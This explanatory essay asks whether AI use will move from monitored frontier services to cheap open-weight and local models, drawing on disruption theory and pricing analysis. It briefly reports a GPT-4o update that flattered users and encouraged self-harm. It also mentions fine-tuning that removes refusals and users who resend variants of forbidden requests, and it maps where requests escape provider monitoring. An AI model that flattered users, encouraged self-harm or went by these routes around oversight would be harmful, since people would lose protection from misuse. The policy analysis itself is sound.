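# Will AI use move from monitored frontier services to cheap and local models?

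## The question and the terms it needs

AI companies sell access to their strongest models through online services, which they monitor for misuse such as extortion and espionage. Software screens what users send and what the models return, and the company can refuse a request or close the user's account. If most people come to need less than the strongest models offer, they may move to cheap models that anyone can download. The companies' checks would then cover a smaller share of AI use, and some misuse would go unmonitored.

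People who make downloadable models accept part of this worry. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, state that once a developer has released a model in this way, it can no longer observe how people use it or trace abuse to a source. Several of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases such models, so the admission runs against their employer's interest. They also cite the International AI Safety Report 2026 for the view that the benefits of release may outweigh the added risk. But they describe what happens after use has moved, and whether it will move is a question about markets. The full worry is a chain of five claims, and it needs all of them:

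1. The needs of mainstream users stop rising as fast as the capability of the strongest models.
2. Cheap models come to meet those needs.
3. Buyers switch to the cheap models.
4. The switched use runs where nobody monitors it.
5. The loss of monitoring makes people less safe.

The claims about needs, cheap models and switching belong to the economics of technology, and the business scholar Clayton Christensen used them to build a well-known theory of why market leaders fall. A product overshoots when it performs better than its mainstream customers can use or will pay for. AI models might never overshoot if people keep finding harder work to give them as they improve. The need threshold for a task is the lowest level of capability that a user finds acceptable. Need thresholds might stop rising, but at a level that cheap models cannot reach. Buyers who could switch may also stay where they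 are, out of habit or because the leading company cuts its prices.

Using a downloadable model, running it on one's own hardware, and being unmonitored are three different things. People tend to merge them, which makes it easy to assume that use is unmonitored once it leaves frontier services. But a firm can use a downloadable model without running it on its own hardware by paying another company to run it, and that company may or may not monitor the use.

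An office that summarises contracts endangers nobody on either kind of service, and no crime goes undetected when it leaves the monitored one. Safety declines if either harmful use moves too or the checks on the remaining use weaken, and other protections don't make up the difference. If each of the five claims has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about one in three.

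### Weights, tokens and two kinds of model

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which a fairly short program uses to turn one piece of text into another. The developer sets the weights through training, which means having the program predict each next token in a vast amount of text and adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve the predictions. A token is a piece of text, roughly three quarters of an English word. Using the finished model is called inference. The program breaks the request into tokens, calculates a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Inference doesn't change the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

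Companies also bill by the token. A 6,000-word contract is about 8,000 tokens, and a 300-word summary is about 400. At the early 2025 prices listed in *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), summarising that contract with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model from Anthropic, would have cost about three cents. With DeepSeek v3, a downloadable model from China, it would have cost about a quarter of a cent. Both models are now old, but the cost is still calculated the same way.

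A closed model, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is one whose weights stay with the developer, so other people can use it only through a service. A frontier API is the online service through which a developer sells access to its strongest closed models, whether customers reach it from their own software or through the developer's apps. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek v3, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code, as Tse and colleagues point out, although many people call these models "open source".

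People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model the vocabulary of building law, for example, or remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take published weights back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the older version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published, because there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

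Someone who is free to download a model may not have the hardware to run it. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, which fill 405 gigabytes of memory even at one byte each. Solaiman and colleagues put the minimum at eight specialised chips costing about $25,000 apiece, or $200,000 in total, not counting the server. A small firm that wants a large open-weight model therefore has good reason to pay someone else to run it. Solaiman and colleagues also note that a model with 8 billion weights, trained to imitate DeepSeek's larger one, can run on a personal computer.

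### The four places where a request can run

Casper and colleagues write that open-weight models "cannot be centrally monitored". The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* contrasts them with closed models, where the company that runs the model controls every point of access. No single company controls all access to an open-weight model, so none can monitor all of its use, but a company may still handle a particular request.

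Suppose the office manager of a small building firm wants a one-page summary of the dates, penalties and exit terms in a 6,000-word supply contract. The instruction is the same wherever the model runs, and the summaries may be similar, but where it runs determines whose machines hold the contract while the model works on it.

A company that handles the contract can see it in two senses. Its software can check the text in passing without keeping a copy, or the company can store the text so that software can compare it with other requests and, if the rules allow, employees can read it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the first arrangement for some business customers. OpenAI does not store their requests or the answers, and its staff cannot read them, but automatic systems still check each exchange.

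On the developer's own service, one company makes the model, runs it and holds the customer's account. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse by customers whose software calls its models. The logs may contain the request, the answer and the output of classifiers, programs that sort text into harmless and suspect. Customers can apply for an exemption. Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy requires at least 30 days' storage by default for the company's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic is temporarily letting some business customers opt out, but its classifiers still run on their requests.

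Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the rule. Some attacks show up only across many requests, as when a user sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden question, hoping one gets through. Employees ordinarily can't read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation that the software has flagged.

If the office manager's software uses such a service, it sends the contract to the developer's machines, where classifiers check it and a model summarizes it. The developer may keep a copy for a month, but very probably no person reads it. If the account looked suspicious, the developer could investigate and block it.

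The firm might instead buy the same closed model through a cloud company, which rents out computing power and sells other firms' software. Who can see the contract then depends on the deal between the cloud company and the model's developer. Under AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon's cloud business stores requests to the Claude Fable models for up to 30 days and may have its staff review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Anthropic does not receive the text. For Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, Amazon stores nothing. Microsoft also does not share requests to OpenAI's models with OpenAI, but its software checks for signs of abuse, and authorised Microsoft employees can read what it flags.

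On Microsoft's cloud, by contrast, Anthropic itself operates Claude and processes the data, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, and InfoQ (2026) reported that automatic safeguards can pass flagged text to Anthropic's safety team. Google's and Anthropic's accounts of Claude on Google's cloud are hard to reconcile. Google Cloud tells customers that they must let it share their data with Anthropic to use Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic states that the stored data stay in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's checks run inside Google's systems.

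The cloud company holds the account, so it can most directly cut the building firm off. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon may email a customer to ask about suspicious use, and may suspend one that breaks the rules or does not reply. The developer also has influence, because it sets the terms on which the cloud company may offer its model. The office manager sees none of this on screen, even though the contract may spend a month in Amazon's storage instead of Anthropic's.

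With an open-weight model, the firm can use an inference host, a company that runs such models on its own servers and sells the output. The developer then has no part in the exchange. For example, Together AI's *Privacy and security* says that Together AI runs DeepSeek's models in North American data centres and passes no requests to DeepSeek. Together AI does forward requests for certain other models to outside providers, unless the customer turns that option off. DeepSeek also sells access to its models directly, in which case it is both developer and host.

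Ordinarily, the host's machines must hold the contract in readable form to summarise it, so the host could check it for misuse. Together AI stores requests and answers by default and may use them to improve its products, though customers can switch this off. Under its *Zero Data Retention* policy, Fireworks, another host, stores neither for open models unless the customer asks, and records only details such as the number of tokens. Either company could screen requests as they pass through, but these storage rules don't show whether it does.

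The big cloud companies are also inference hosts, and they sometimes apply lighter rules to open-weight models than to closed ones. AWS stores flagged requests to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempts gpt-oss-120b, although its general power to suspend customers still applies. Knowing which company bills the customer is therefore not enough to tell who can see a request. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, sells models from several developers under different storage rules, including the 30-day rule for Claude Fable.

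Suppose the manager's contract goes to Fireworks. Fireworks holds it in temporary memory for the length of the request, or a few minutes longer, and then keeps only a record that a customer sent about 8,000 tokens and received about 400. If Fireworks closed the firm's account, the firm could still use the model by opening an account with another host that runs the same weights, or by downloading them.

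In local inference, the model runs on the user's own hardware and no outside company handles the request. The manager downloads a small open-weight model to a laptop and can summarize the contract there, even with the internet disconnected. Many users choose local inference for privacy. In *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models at home, one member described using a model in therapy work, where patients' confidentiality ruled out an online service. Solaiman and colleagues point out that the same arrangement lets a malicious user produce harmful material unobserved. No developer or host can cut such a user off. If the laptop belongs to the building firm, the firm can still inspect it and set rules for its use.

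Self-hosting is the wider term and also covers rented hardware. The building firm could rent a machine in a data centre, load the weights onto it and run the model there. The cloud company that owns the machine would know who was paying and could end the rental, but it would not be operating the model. The manager's request would reach the model unchecked unless the firm had installed a check itself.

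## How overshoot is supposed to displace a leading product

The building firm may move its contract summaries to a cheap open-weight model if those summaries are good enough that it sees no reason to pay for better ones. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) traced the fall of leading companies to similar choices by buyers. His main evidence came from disk drives, which store a computer's data on spinning magnetic disks. He collected the specifications of every model introduced worldwide between 1975 and 1994.

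Of the seventeen companies making disk drives in 1976, all except IBM's disk-drive operation had failed or been acquired by 1995. Bad engineering could not explain the failures, because the established firms led every advance that gave their existing customers more of what they already wanted, including one that cost IBM and its rivals more than $100 million each.

### Two lines and a crossing

Christensen's explanation starts from a graph of the performance that the industry supplies and the performance that a typical customer demands. For disk drives, performance meant mainly capacity. In 1974 a typical mainframe, the large central computer of a company or government office, came with about 130 megabytes of disk space, and that figure grew by 15% a year. The drives of the time used 14-inch disks, and the capacity of the average new model grew by 22% a year. At those rates, the capacity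 demanded grows about fourfold in ten years, while the capacity supplied grows more than sevenfold.

A later chapter of the book, *Performance Provided, Market Demand, and the Product Life Cycle*, calls this kind of overshoot performance oversupply. The drive makers still had a good reason to keep adding capacity, since scientific and supercomputer users would buy it. More generally, Christensen (2015) explains in *What is disruptive innovation* that the most demanding customers are usually also the most profitable, so a well-run company improves its product for them and exceeds what its other customers need.

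Overshoot doesn't displace a leading product until a rival product appears. Between 1978 and 1980, several new firms brought out 8-inch drives holding 10 to 40 megabytes. Mainframe makers wanted 300 to 400 megabytes, so they had no use for the new drives. The firms sold instead to makers of minicomputers, which stood beside a desk and had no room for a 14-inch drive. Those customers at first paid more per megabyte than mainframe makers did because they valued the smaller size.

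The capacity that minicomputer users demanded then grew by about 25% a year, while the makers of 8-inch drives raised capacity by more than 40% a year. By the mid-1980s 8-inch drives held enough for the smaller mainframes and cost less per megabyte than 14-inch drives. They took over that part of the market within three or four years. Two-thirds of the 14-inch manufacturers never introduced an 8-inch model, the rest did so about two years late, and all of them eventually left the industry.

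The new drives became good enough for some customers sooner than for others. Drives that held 40 megabytes in 1980 would have needed roughly ten years, at the growth rates Christensen reports, to reach the capacity a typical mainframe required. They took over the market for smaller mainframes in about half that time, because those customers needed less capacity.

Once two products both hold enough, a buyer can choose between them on other grounds. The next new drive, with 5.25-inch disks, shows how different those grounds could be. Christensen compares typical models from 1981:

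| | 8-inch drive, for minicomputers | 5.25-inch drive, for desktop computers |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 MB | 10 MB |
| Time to reach data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |
| Volume | 566 cubic inches | 150 cubic inches |
| Price per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |

A minicomputer maker comparing capacity, speed and price per megabyte would have found the smaller drive worse on all three. But 10 megabytes might be plenty for someone building a desktop computer, and the smaller drive would fit in the case and save $1,000.

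The leading companies saw these products coming. In early 1985, engineers at Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, had working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive. Seagate showed them to its customers, who built desktop computers and wanted 40 to 60 megabytes. The prototypes held 20 and cost more per megabyte. The customers showed little interest, so Seagate lowered its sales forecast and its executives cancelled the project. Two years later a new company, Conner Peripherals, began selling 3.5-inch drives for portable computers and took in $113 million in its first year. Seagate entered the market in 1988, when 3.5-inch drives first had enough capacity for desktop computers. Christensen judges that Seagate's executives had read their own market accurately, and that their customers held them captive.

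Open-weight models could play the role of the small disk drives. They are weaker than the best closed models, but some can run privately on a laptop. The analogy assumes that performance improves faster than customers' needs grow. In a passage quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor hold that improvement "almost always" outstrips what customers can use, a claim that later researchers have tested in many other industries. Measurements confirm it for disk drives, but it would have to be shown for AI, since demand for capability may also speed up.

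### Adner's correction: a minimum but no maximum

At the same price, almost anyone would take the larger drive, but a single demand line suggests that customers want a set amount and place no value on more. In *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* (2002), the strategy scholar Ron Adner models mathematically how buyers value a product as it improves. His buyers require a minimum level of performance. Beyond it they still value improvement, but each further step is worth less to them, until a lower price attracts them more than the next improvement does.

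A product has to meet two thresholds for such a buyer. The functional threshold is the lowest performance at which the buyer will consider the product at any price. It is similar to the need threshold for an AI task. The net utility threshold depends on the highest price the buyer would pay for a product that only just meets the functional threshold.

Adner combines performance and price in a form that economists call Cobb–Douglas, in which each is raised to a power and the results are multiplied. A simplified version, with only one kind of performance, is:

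U = (F − F₀ + 1)ᵃ × (1/P)¹⁻ᵃ

Here U is utility, the buyer's overall satisfaction with the purchase. F is the product's performance, F₀ is the functional threshold and P is the price. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight the buyer gives to performance. If F is below F₀, utility is zero. At the threshold the first bracket equals 1, and it grows without limit as F rises.

An invented buyer with a weight of one third on performance would pay at most $100 for a product that just meets the threshold. The most this buyer would pay rises to $200 when the bracket reaches 4, $300 at 9 and $400 at 16. Raising that maximum by $100 takes three units of improvement the first time, five the second and seven the third.

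Now suppose the leading product is at level 16 and costs $200, while a rival costs $100. The buyer switches as soon as the rival passes level 4, a quarter of the leader's level, even though the buyer would still prefer the leader at equal prices. Once the rival reaches 9, the leader can win the buyer back only by cutting its price below about $133. A cheaper product can therefore take buyers long before it catches up, though a leader with room to cut its price can delay the loss.

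The model also explains why some cheap products never leave their corner of the market. Adner considers groups of buyers who value different kinds of performance, as mainframe makers valued capacity and minicomputer makers valued small size. Preference overlap is the degree to which improvements that one group values are also valuable to the other. Preference symmetry concerns whether this holds equally in both directions. Adner ran the model as a computer simulation and found three outcomes:

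- Isolation: with little overlap, each company keeps its own customers and the two hardly compete.
- Convergence: with large and symmetric overlap, each company enters the other's market and they fight over the same buyers.
- Disruption: with asymmetric overlap, one company takes the other's customers and keeps its own.

The 8-inch drive fits the third pattern. Its makers added capacity for minicomputer users, and mainframe users wanted capacity too. The makers of 14-inch drives were also adding capacity, but that did not make their drives fit into a smaller machine.

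AI has some of this asymmetry. A better model that runs on a laptop also has some value to customers of the frontier APIs, but the therapist in the Reddit forum who could not send patients' words to an online service gains nothing when a developer improves a model that needs a room full of servers. However, many buyers choose open-weight models mainly because they are cheap, and a frontier company can offer them a cheaper model of its own. For those buyers, convergence seems more likely.

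### A switching rule for AI models

A disk drive had to hold enough data for everything its owner did. Someone who uses AI can pick a different model for each request, so the choice can be worked out one task at a time. Suppose a task is worth V dollars to the user if the model succeeds and costs L dollars if it fails, for instance because someone has to find and repair the mistake. A model that succeeds with probability p and charges P is then worth, on average:

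pV − (1 − p)L − P

Subtracting this amount for the cheap model from the same amount for the frontier model gives a rule. The user should choose the cheap model when:

(success rate of the frontier model − success rate of the cheap model) × (V + L) < difference in price

The user has V + L at stake, because a failure means both losing the value and bearing the cost. Two invented cases show how the rule works.

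In the first, an office has a model summarise its incoming email. The frontier model produces a good summary 99% of the time and the cheap model 97%. Each email has $2 at stake, and the frontier model costs $0.06 more per email. Its extra reliability is worth only 2% of $2, or $0.04, so the cheap model is the better choice.

In the second case, a software company wants a large change to its program. The frontier model succeeds 80% of the time and the cheap one 60%. A success is worth $500 more to the company than a failure, and the frontier model costs $9 more. The extra reliability is worth 20% of $500, or $100, so the frontier model is the better buy, and would be even if the price difference were ten times as large.

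A user should be indifferent between the two models when the amount at stake equals the price difference divided by the difference in success rates, which is $3 for the email and $45 for the code. An office that would lose a client by overlooking one deadline in an email has far more than $3 at stake, so it should pay for the better model even though the task is the same.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, arrive at nearly the same rule. Their "price of error", the amount a user would pay to avoid one error, corresponds to V + L. They suggest perhaps $1 for a shop's search engine and more than $100 for a hospital's medical notes. For a medical diagnosis they estimate $333, based on the average malpractice payout and the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. That figure leaves out the harm to patients who never sue. Any such rule has this limit, because buyers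 choose by the costs that fall on them.

Zellinger and Thomson then tested six models on 500 of the hardest questions in a set of competition mathematics problems. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. They were worth the extra money once an error cost the user more than 1 to 20 cents, depending on the comparison. A mistake that means repeating five minutes of work costs more than 20 cents at any wage above $2.40 an hour. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that people should usually use the most powerful model available for meaningful work.

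That advice is weaker when waiting time is counted. When Zellinger and Thomson priced each minute of delay at $5, the reasoning models were generally the better choice only if an error cost more than about $10. The most powerful model also need not be closed. Of the three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 was closed, but the ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba were open-weight. All six models tested are now old, and the break-even points apply only to those models on mathematics problems. The size of a typical stake relative to the price of a request does carry over to other models and tasks.

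### How the choice differs from task to task

Frontier models seem to overshoot the needs of some tasks. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) compares a small, cheap model with fourteen frontier systems at spotting toxic comments. Given one toxic and one harmless comment, the cheap model would rate the toxic one higher about 83% of the time, and the best frontier system about 90%. Only that frontier system beat the cheap model by a statistically significant margin, though the sample was small enough to hide real differences. At $0.000025 per decision, the cheap model could check a billion comments for $25,000, while the others would cost 20 to 300 times as much, or $500,000 to $7.5 million. Because little is at stake in most individual comments, a platform could reasonably accept a few more mistakes.

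Long tasks are different because errors accumulate, so a small difference in accuracy per step can become a large difference in how often the task is completed. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, consider AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 36% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time.

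Failed attempts also use energy. In the same example, the weaker model uses a tenth of the energy per call. But when a 20-step task is repeated until it succeeds, the weaker model uses about a quarter of the energy per completed task, and at 60 steps its advantage is gone. Siraj and Barbati tested this on 15 open-weight models with two artificial tasks for agents. At 20 steps, a model with 3 billion weights used a tenth of the energy of one with 27 billion. At 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion weights used almost four times as much energy as one with 8 billion. In 72 of 88 cases, their formula correctly identified the task length at which one model began to use less energy than the other.

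When a user tries only once, a longer task favours the frontier model only if the stake grows too. In the 20-step example, the difference in success rate grows from 4 to 46 percentage points, about elevenfold, while the difference in price grows twentyfold if the price per step stays the same. The stake usually does grow, because a longer task replaces more human work.

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, Grok 4.5 fully or almost fully completed 28.3% of the tasks at about $11 per task, while MiniMax M3 completed 6.5% at about $6. Under the switching rule, Grok is the better buy for anyone with more than about $23 at stake per task, which is little for tasks that took the models an hour and a half on average. The most expensive model, GPT-5.4, cost about $26 per task but completed far fewer tasks than Grok, so a higher price did not guarantee better results.

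Which model is cheapest can depend on how well a company can tolerate failed attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts by each model at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.6-sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, about 13 cents, and GPT-6 Astra came eighth. When only tasks that a model completed in all 20 attempts counted, GPT-5.4 was cheapest, followed by GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-5.6-sol. This second ranking is more relevant to a company that cannot tolerate failures.

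### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares two models and assumes that at least one is worth using. A model is worth using only if its success rate exceeds the need threshold, (L + P) / (V + L). Suppose that in the coding case a success is worth $300 (V), a failure costs $200 (L) and the cheap model's price is $1 (P). The threshold is then about 40%, and the cheap model's 60% success rate exceeds it. If a success were worth only $100 and a failure cost $400, the stake would still be $500, but the threshold would be 80.2%, far above the cheap model's success rate. The frontier model, at $10, would fall just short of its own threshold of 82%, so the company should leave the work to its programmers.

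Users can also try the cheap model first and pay for the strong one only when the first answer looks doubtful. This arrangement, called a cascade, works only if something can tell good answers from bad. In Zellinger and Thomson's tests, sending every question straight to the strong model was usually better when an error cost more than 10 cents and delay mattered little. The exception was a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B, which was mediocre at maths but unusually good at recognising its own mistakes. Zellinger and Thomson also point out that asking the cheap model again helps less than one might expect, because a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again.

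Switching also has a cost. In the email case, the office gains 2 cents per message by switching. If choosing, testing and connecting the new model takes $5,000 of staff time, the office must process 250,000 emails to recover that cost. Users who value keeping their text away from outside companies gain more from switching, and for some of them privacy outweighs everything else.

A general fall in prices pushes buyers towards the frontier. Suppose both models in the email case become ten times cheaper. The price difference drops from 6 cents to 0.6 cents, but the extra reliability is still worth 4 cents, so the frontier model becomes the better buy. The cheap model would be the better buy again only if its reliability came within 0.3 percentage points of the frontier model's. In Adner's function, by contrast, only the ratio of the two prices matters, so an equal percentage fall in both changes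 nothing. The switching rule seems the better guide where AI does paid work, because wages and the cost of mistakes don't fall along with the price of tokens.

Overshoot therefore depends on the task. The same model can be far more capable than a company needs for sorting email but not nearly capable enough to rewrite its software, and the company can buy a different model for each. Christensen's mainframe makers couldn't divide their purchases this way, because each machine needed a drive big enough for its largest job. A frontier AI company could lose most simple requests and still keep the customers for whom failure is expensive.

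The leading provider might not lose the simple requests either, because it can sell cheap models itself. In *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, Mahmood (2026) studies providers that offer a cheap standard model and a slower, stronger one, and choose which handles each request, as OpenAI does with GPT-5. For tasks where users give up after one failure, the provider's best policy has the same form as the switching rule. It uses the standard model when the difference in the models' chances of success, multiplied by the income it expects to lose from a disappointed user, is less than the difference in their running costs. Mahmood also notes that subscribers pay a flat fee. Until they reach a usage limit, an extra request to the strong model takes them more time but no more money, so the price difference in the switching rule disappears.

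Disk-drive makers sometimes managed the same thing. When a new firm introduced a 2.5-inch drive in 1989, Conner followed within about a year and took 95% of the market. Its existing customers made laptops and wanted the smaller drive, so listening to them led Conner to the right product. *Disruptive Timing*, a game-theory study of when newcomers enter and leaders respond, argues that leaders survive more often than Christensen's original theory suggests. A leader may rationally wait while a new technology is immature, then adopt it and share the market. The study's example is Google, which held back from replacing its profitable search engine with a chatbot after OpenAI released ChatGPT. If a frontier company answers cheap rivals with its own cheap closed model, customers' requests stay on its servers, where it can still check them for misuse.

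## How often overshoot has explained what happened

Christensen and Raynor's "almost always" is a claim about frequency, so researchers can check it by counting cases. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh did this in a 2015 article for *MIT Sloan Management Review*. They took 77 cases given as examples of disruption in *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, *The Innovator's Solution*, including department stores, meatpacking, discount airlines, email and eBay.

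King and Baatartogtokh surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each case, promising anonymity to encourage unbiased answers. The 79 experts included historians of particular industries, business professors, computer scientists and the head of medical imaging at a large hospital. The interviewers didn't mention disruptive innovation until the end of each interview. They asked whether the leading companies had been improving their products before the newcomer appeared, and whether the improvement outpaced what most customers could absorb. They also asked whether the leaders could have made a simpler, cheaper product at a profit, whether any law or contract stopped them from adopting the innovation, and whether the innovation caused them to flounder. If experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer that favoured the theory.

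| Element of the theory | Cases where experts saw it | Cases where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders were improving their products | 53 | 24 |
| The improvement overshot customers' needs | 17 | 60 |
| Leaders were able to respond | 47 | 30 |
| Leaders floundered as a result | 48 | 29 |

Only seven cases (9%) had all four elements, including Amazon and the accounting program QuickBooks. Overshoot was by far the rarest element, missing from 78% of the cases.

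By these counts, overshoot can explain only a minority of the cases in which leaders floundered. Leaders floundered in 48 cases and overshot their customers' needs in 17. Between 7 and 17 of the 48 cases involved overshoot, or 15% to 35%, so in at least 31 cases leaders floundered without overshooting. Overshoot may not have caused all of the failures it accompanied.

Computer animation, for example, replaced hand animation because drawing by hand cost too much. Search engines replaced printed directories such as the Yellow Pages, but two business professors doubted that the directories had ever exceeded anyone's needs. An expert on surgery asked what overshoot could mean in that field, and whether it would be "too little risk of death."

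King and Baatartogtokh found other recurring causes. In at least 40% of the cases, changed conditions gave large companies a bigger cost advantage. For example, railways and ice-cooled wagons let a few huge meatpacking plants supply the whole country, and local butchers could not match their costs. In at least 30%, a new opportunity drew in so many newcomers that some of them were bound to find a better business model than the established firms, as happened with roadside restaurants after the Second World War. Other leaders, including the American steel companies, were already weak because they had promised pensions and health care they could no longer afford.

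### Where the extra computing power went

The experts thought overshoot was infrequent even in computing, where King and Baatartogtokh had expected it to be common because performance rises so fast. The speed of local networks, which connect the computers in an office, rose rapidly, for example, but customers kept finding ways to use it. Christensen and Raynor had used computing to illustrate overshoot. They wrote that in 1983 typists had to pause for the processor to catch up, but that twenty years later processors were faster than mainstream customers could use.

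Companies also used spare power to reach people who had found computers too difficult. Apple gave the first Macintosh, released in 1984, a powerful processor so that it could run an interface of pictures and windows. That processor might have seemed excessive for what existing users needed. AI developers could also use extra capability to reach more people, for instance by making a model work well for those who give it vague instructions.

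Christensen's forecast about disk drives, the industry he had studied, also failed. In 1995 he and Joseph Bower wrote that disk-drive companies were neglecting the new 1.8-inch drives in an "eerily familiar" way, and suggested that newcomers would displace companies that kept to 2.5-inch drives. Gary Marks, a marketing executive at Conner Peripherals, disagreed in public. Bower and Christensen replied that Marks was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". By 2015 the larger 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry and nobody made 1.8-inch drives. Christensen had better data on disk drives than a forecaster is likely to have on any young industry.

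A later forecast went wrong because the established technology kept improving. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-ray imaging. Instead, advances in X-ray scanning, and then magnetic resonance imaging, confined ultrasound to specialised uses such as prenatal care. An open-weight model that improves quickly could likewise remain a niche product if closed models improve just as quickly in ways buyers value.

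### How much weight the survey can bear

Christensen and Raynor picked the 77 cases as examples of their theory, so overshoot should be more common among them than in business generally. But many of the cases are a poor guide to AI, because the leading companies weren't improving their products, and a product that isn't improving can hardly overshoot. Local butchers, for example, had used the same tools for decades before the big meatpackers arrived. AI companies are plainly improving their products. The leaders were doing so in 53 of the cases, and at most 17 of those, or about a third, involved overshoot.

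The survey question was also about what most customers could absorb, but a cheap rival can start by serving a minority who have more than they need. And customers may be able to use an improvement without being willing to pay for it, like the buyers in Adner's model. Hand animation may be an example, since people thought the drawings cost too much, not that they were too good. The survey is therefore strong evidence that products don't usually improve beyond what people can use, but weaker evidence against the idea that many buyers stop paying for improvement.

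Hindsight could also have biased the answers. An expert who knows what offices eventually did with faster networks may forget that some of them had more speed than they needed for a year or two. A cheaper supplier could have won those customers during that time.

The survey had 79 experts for 77 cases, so one person's judgement probably decided many of them, and because the experts are anonymous, other researchers can't easily question them again. King was also already a critic of Christensen's theory. *Deflating Disruption Theory*, an article from the Tuck School of Business at King's own university, mentions two earlier papers in which he and Chris Tucci had found flaws in it. Still, the experts would have to have misjudged 22 of the 60 cases without overshoot for a majority of all the cases to show it, and the rule for settling disagreements already favoured Christensen.

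### Recognising disruption before it happens

A historian can draw Christensen's two lines, performance supplied and performance demanded, from records, but a forecaster has to guess where both will go, with little history to extend if the technology is young. Christensen recommended charts of these lines as the best way he knew to identify disruptive technologies. Danneels, in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* (2004), objects that it isn't clear how anyone could draw them reliably in advance.

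Danneels also points out that one or two kinds of performance decided most purchases of disk drives, whereas car buyers weigh safety, range, styling, running costs and much else. AI is more like a car. A model can be good enough at writing but too slow, or accurate on short tasks but unreliable on long ones, so there may be no single point at which models become good enough.

All of Christensen's case studies concerned technologies that succeeded. Danneels gives Iridium, a satellite phone system, as an example of a potentially disruptive technology that failed. Without counting such failures, nobody can tell how often a technology that looks disruptive succeeds.

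Even the history of disk drives is in dispute. Danneels cites McKendrick, Doner and Haggard, who found that only the move to 5.25-inch drives clearly fitted Christensen's pattern of newcomers winning and established firms failing. King and Tucci found that firms with more experience in earlier drives were more likely to enter new markets and less likely to leave the industry. Danneels acknowledges that their finding doesn't refute Christensen, because a firm can survive and still lose its lead.

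### A test that includes the failures

Danneels called for a study that would follow new technologies over decades, whether or not they succeeded. Sood and Tellis did something close to this in *Demystifying Disruption* (2010). They traced every technology that companies had ever sold in seven markets: lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording and painkillers. They followed these 36 technologies for an average of about 50 years. They defined a technology by its scientific principle, so incandescent bulbs and LEDs count as two technologies, but large and small fluorescent lamps count as one.

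People use "disruption" for several different events, and Sood and Tellis separated three of them:

- Technology disruption: the new technology overtakes the dominant one on the main measure of performance, such as the resolution of a monitor.
- Firm disruption: a company selling the new technology gains a larger market share than the biggest company selling the old one.
- Demand disruption: products based on the new technology together gain a larger share of the market than products based on the old one.

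Incandescent bulbs dominated sales for decades after other lamps outperformed them. The worry about monitoring is mainly about demand, because open-weight models could handle most AI use without becoming the best models or making any one company the market leader.

Of the 36 technologies, 45% caused no disruption. Another 33% overtook the old technology in performance but did not unseat the leading firm. The remaining 22% (eight technologies) overtook the old technology and unseated the leading firm.

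Christensen's theory is about products that start out worse on the main measure, as 17 of the 36 technologies did. The percentages that Sood and Tellis report imply that five of these 17 displaced a leading firm. Established companies had introduced three of the five, so only two were cases of a newcomer displacing a leading firm with a product that started out worse.

Sood and Tellis also estimated how various factors changed the chance of disruption in a given year. Technologies from newcomers were less likely to cause it, and technologies that started out worse were less likely to unseat a leading firm. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis 2011), the version published in *Marketing Science*, reports the same conclusions. The second result is fragile because it rests on eight cases of a leading firm being unseated and a model with six factors besides the passage of time. The raw counts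 point the other way, with 5 of the 17 technologies that started out worse unseating a leading firm, compared with 3 of the 19 that started out better.

In support of Christensen, a technology that entered the market at a lower price than the old one was more likely to disrupt it. Few entered at a lower price, however, and only two of the 17 that started out worse were also cheaper. There are therefore few precedents for open-weight models, many of which are both worse and cheaper. In a later article, *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2014) add that price mattered less than quality, and that expensive newcomers also succeeded when they were better.

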